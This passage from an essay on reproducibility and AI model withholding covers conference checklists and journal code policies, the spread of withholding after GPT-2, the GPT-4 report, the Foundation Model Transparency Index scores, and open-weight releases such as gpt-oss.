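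The same guidelines cover withheld models. If a paper's main contribution is a new model, other researchers need some way to use or rebuild it. Developers of a closed model may restrict access, for instance to registered users, but must leave others some way to verify the results. This rule is sensible but loose, since a public API would probably satisfy it even though the developer can change the underlying model the following week.

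Authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse also have to describe their safeguards, and the 2026 NeurIPS handbook links the checklist to a code of ethics on social harm. So authors are asked on the same form to share more and to consider the possible effects of sharing, and they have to resolve any conflict between the two themselves.

NeurIPS also gives replicators some credit. In 2026 it has a track for reproducibility papers that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has already accepted. Even for this track, NeurIPS only "strongly recommended" that authors share their code.

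The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, publishes authors' completed checklists beside their papers. In the checklist for *A Survey of Peer Review Process, Evaluation, and the Future*, for example, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) answered "yes" to whether they had discussed potential risks and pointed to section 5. Readers can check that answer against the section, which they couldn't do if only reviewers saw the checklist.

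The ACL's ethics policy encourages authors who need language models for their research to use open ones. Its shared reviewing system also advises reviewers not to routinely demand comparisons with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other venue with a policy on studying closed models, even though surveys show that researchers use them widely. The advice to reviewers protects authors from having to buy access to a product that may soon change. But a paper that claims to have built the best system available should still compare it with the strongest rivals, open or closed.

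Leading scientific journals have stricter written rules, but they allow exceptions. *Science* requires authors to deposit their code in a public repository, but lets them agree on an alternative with the editor in rare cases involving security or commercial interests. *Nature* has a similar exception, which it used for AlphaFold 3. For a withheld model, the exceptions matter more than the rules, because its developer can nearly always give a security or commercial reason.

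Some evidence suggests that checklists change what authors report. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced its first reproducibility checklist and a policy asking for code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, found that about 75 per cent of accepted papers linked to code, compared with about half the year before. The existing trend alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in one year, but the code policy may have contributed more than the checklist. Only about a third of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them.

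A later study of more than 10,000 checklist responses at language conferences found that papers reported hyperparameters and summary statistics more often after the checklist was introduced. Researchers said they would release their code for only 46 per cent of submissions. Reviewers rated those papers as easier to reproduce, but a reviewer's impression is much weaker evidence than an attempt to reproduce the results, and released code had made no significant difference in Raff's attempts. The rules therefore seem to have made papers more complete, but nobody has shown how much they have raised the share of results that can be reproduced.

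When a model is withheld, a reviewer could achieve more by asking for evidence that fits the claim, such as the test program and individual answers behind a benchmark score, or repeatable small-scale comparisons that support a new design. If the authors can't provide this, the reviewer can ask them to narrow the claim to what the published evidence supports, which doesn't require anyone to reveal confidential information.

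### How withholding spread after GPT-2

At first, other laboratories followed OpenAI more than its critics expected. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only smaller models. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a large model would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed from. AI21 thought OpenAI had overstated the risk but deferred to it out of respect. In early 2020, Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion parameters.

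Some of this caution was for show. Microsoft released another chatbot without the short piece of code that produces its replies, and one of the developers then linked to replacements that other people had written. "Cameron", Shevlane's source at OpenAI, believed the controversy over GPT-2 had changed how the press covered such releases, so companies now feared bad publicity.

In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own computers and charged customers to use the model through an API, instead of using staged release. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, design and mixture of training data. OpenAI gave one safety reason for using an API, that it could cut off anyone who misused the model, and two others: the income would pay for research, and few outsiders could afford to run such a large model. That September it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

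This time copying took much longer. In July 2020 Leahy, who had withheld his GPT-2 for the sake of the norm, co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open GPT-3. It released useful smaller models, but the public could not freely download a language model of GPT-3's full size until July 2022, about two years after GPT-3's paper, when an international research project released BLOOM.

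When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's description as well as the trained model. The technical report contained many test scores but not the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. Outsiders could no longer do even the parameter arithmetic that had exposed the miscount in the GPT-2 paper. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

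Google DeepMind had published much of the research that its rivals built on, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had become more selective. Current and former researchers said that generative AI papers the company considered strategic now faced a six-month embargo and had to pass more layers of approval. They said the aim was to protect Google's competitive position. Delaying a paper by six months harms verification less than never publishing it, but readers can't know which results the company decided never to publish.

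The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures how much developers disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators about its data, computing and testing, and how its models are used.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
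| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | 14 |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because the researchers began asking companies for information directly, and some disclosed things they had not published before. For 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and scored a different set of companies, so the 2024 average of 58 and the 2025 average of 40 are not directly comparable. Still, an average of 40 means that most developers withheld most of what the researchers looked for, and they were especially secretive about training data and compute. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can sell models and disclose nearly everything on the list.

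The index also shows that publishing weights is only one part of openness. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have published weights that anyone can run, but have disclosed little about how they trained the models.

By late 2026, some companies, many of them Chinese, were publishing the weights of large models, while the laboratories with the strongest models were selling access to them or limiting it to partners. OpenAI had done both. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it retrained a copy for harmful work in biology and hacking to see how dangerous an abuser could make it. That test addresses the second premise of the case for withholding much more directly than OpenAI's hand-picked stories did in 2019.

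### How much GPT-2 had to do with it

For someone trying to verify results, OpenAI never really stopped withholding its models after GPT-2. It offered GPT-3 and GPT-4 through an API but did not release the models themselves. The Decoder counts API access as a release, so it describes GPT-2 as a precedent that the industry soon dropped. In its account, companies tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, until Anthropic went back to withholding with Mythos Preview. That account is right about what the public could use.

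GPT-2 had some influence, giving developers a respectable reason not to publish and a term, "staged release", for publishing gradually. Clark also took the idea with him when he left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. The engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that the staged release had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later projects.

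But commercial competition would probably have produced much of the same secrecy without GPT-2. Between 2019 and 2023 language models went from research projects to products that cost many millions of dollars to train, and companies rarely give such products to competitors. The pattern of disclosure fits this explanation. Fear of misuse can justify withholding weights, and perhaps a training recipe, but GPT-4's parameter count is useful to a rival laboratory and not to a spammer. Some people would call keeping it from rivals a safety measure too, because it might slow a race to build more dangerous systems, though a company that makes this argument also profits from the secrecy.

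How long a developer withholds a model is some evidence of its motives. If the developer fears misuse, its reason for withholding should weaken once people can download an equally capable model elsewhere. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 within months of this happening. It has not released GPT-3's weights, although stronger open-weight models have been available for years.
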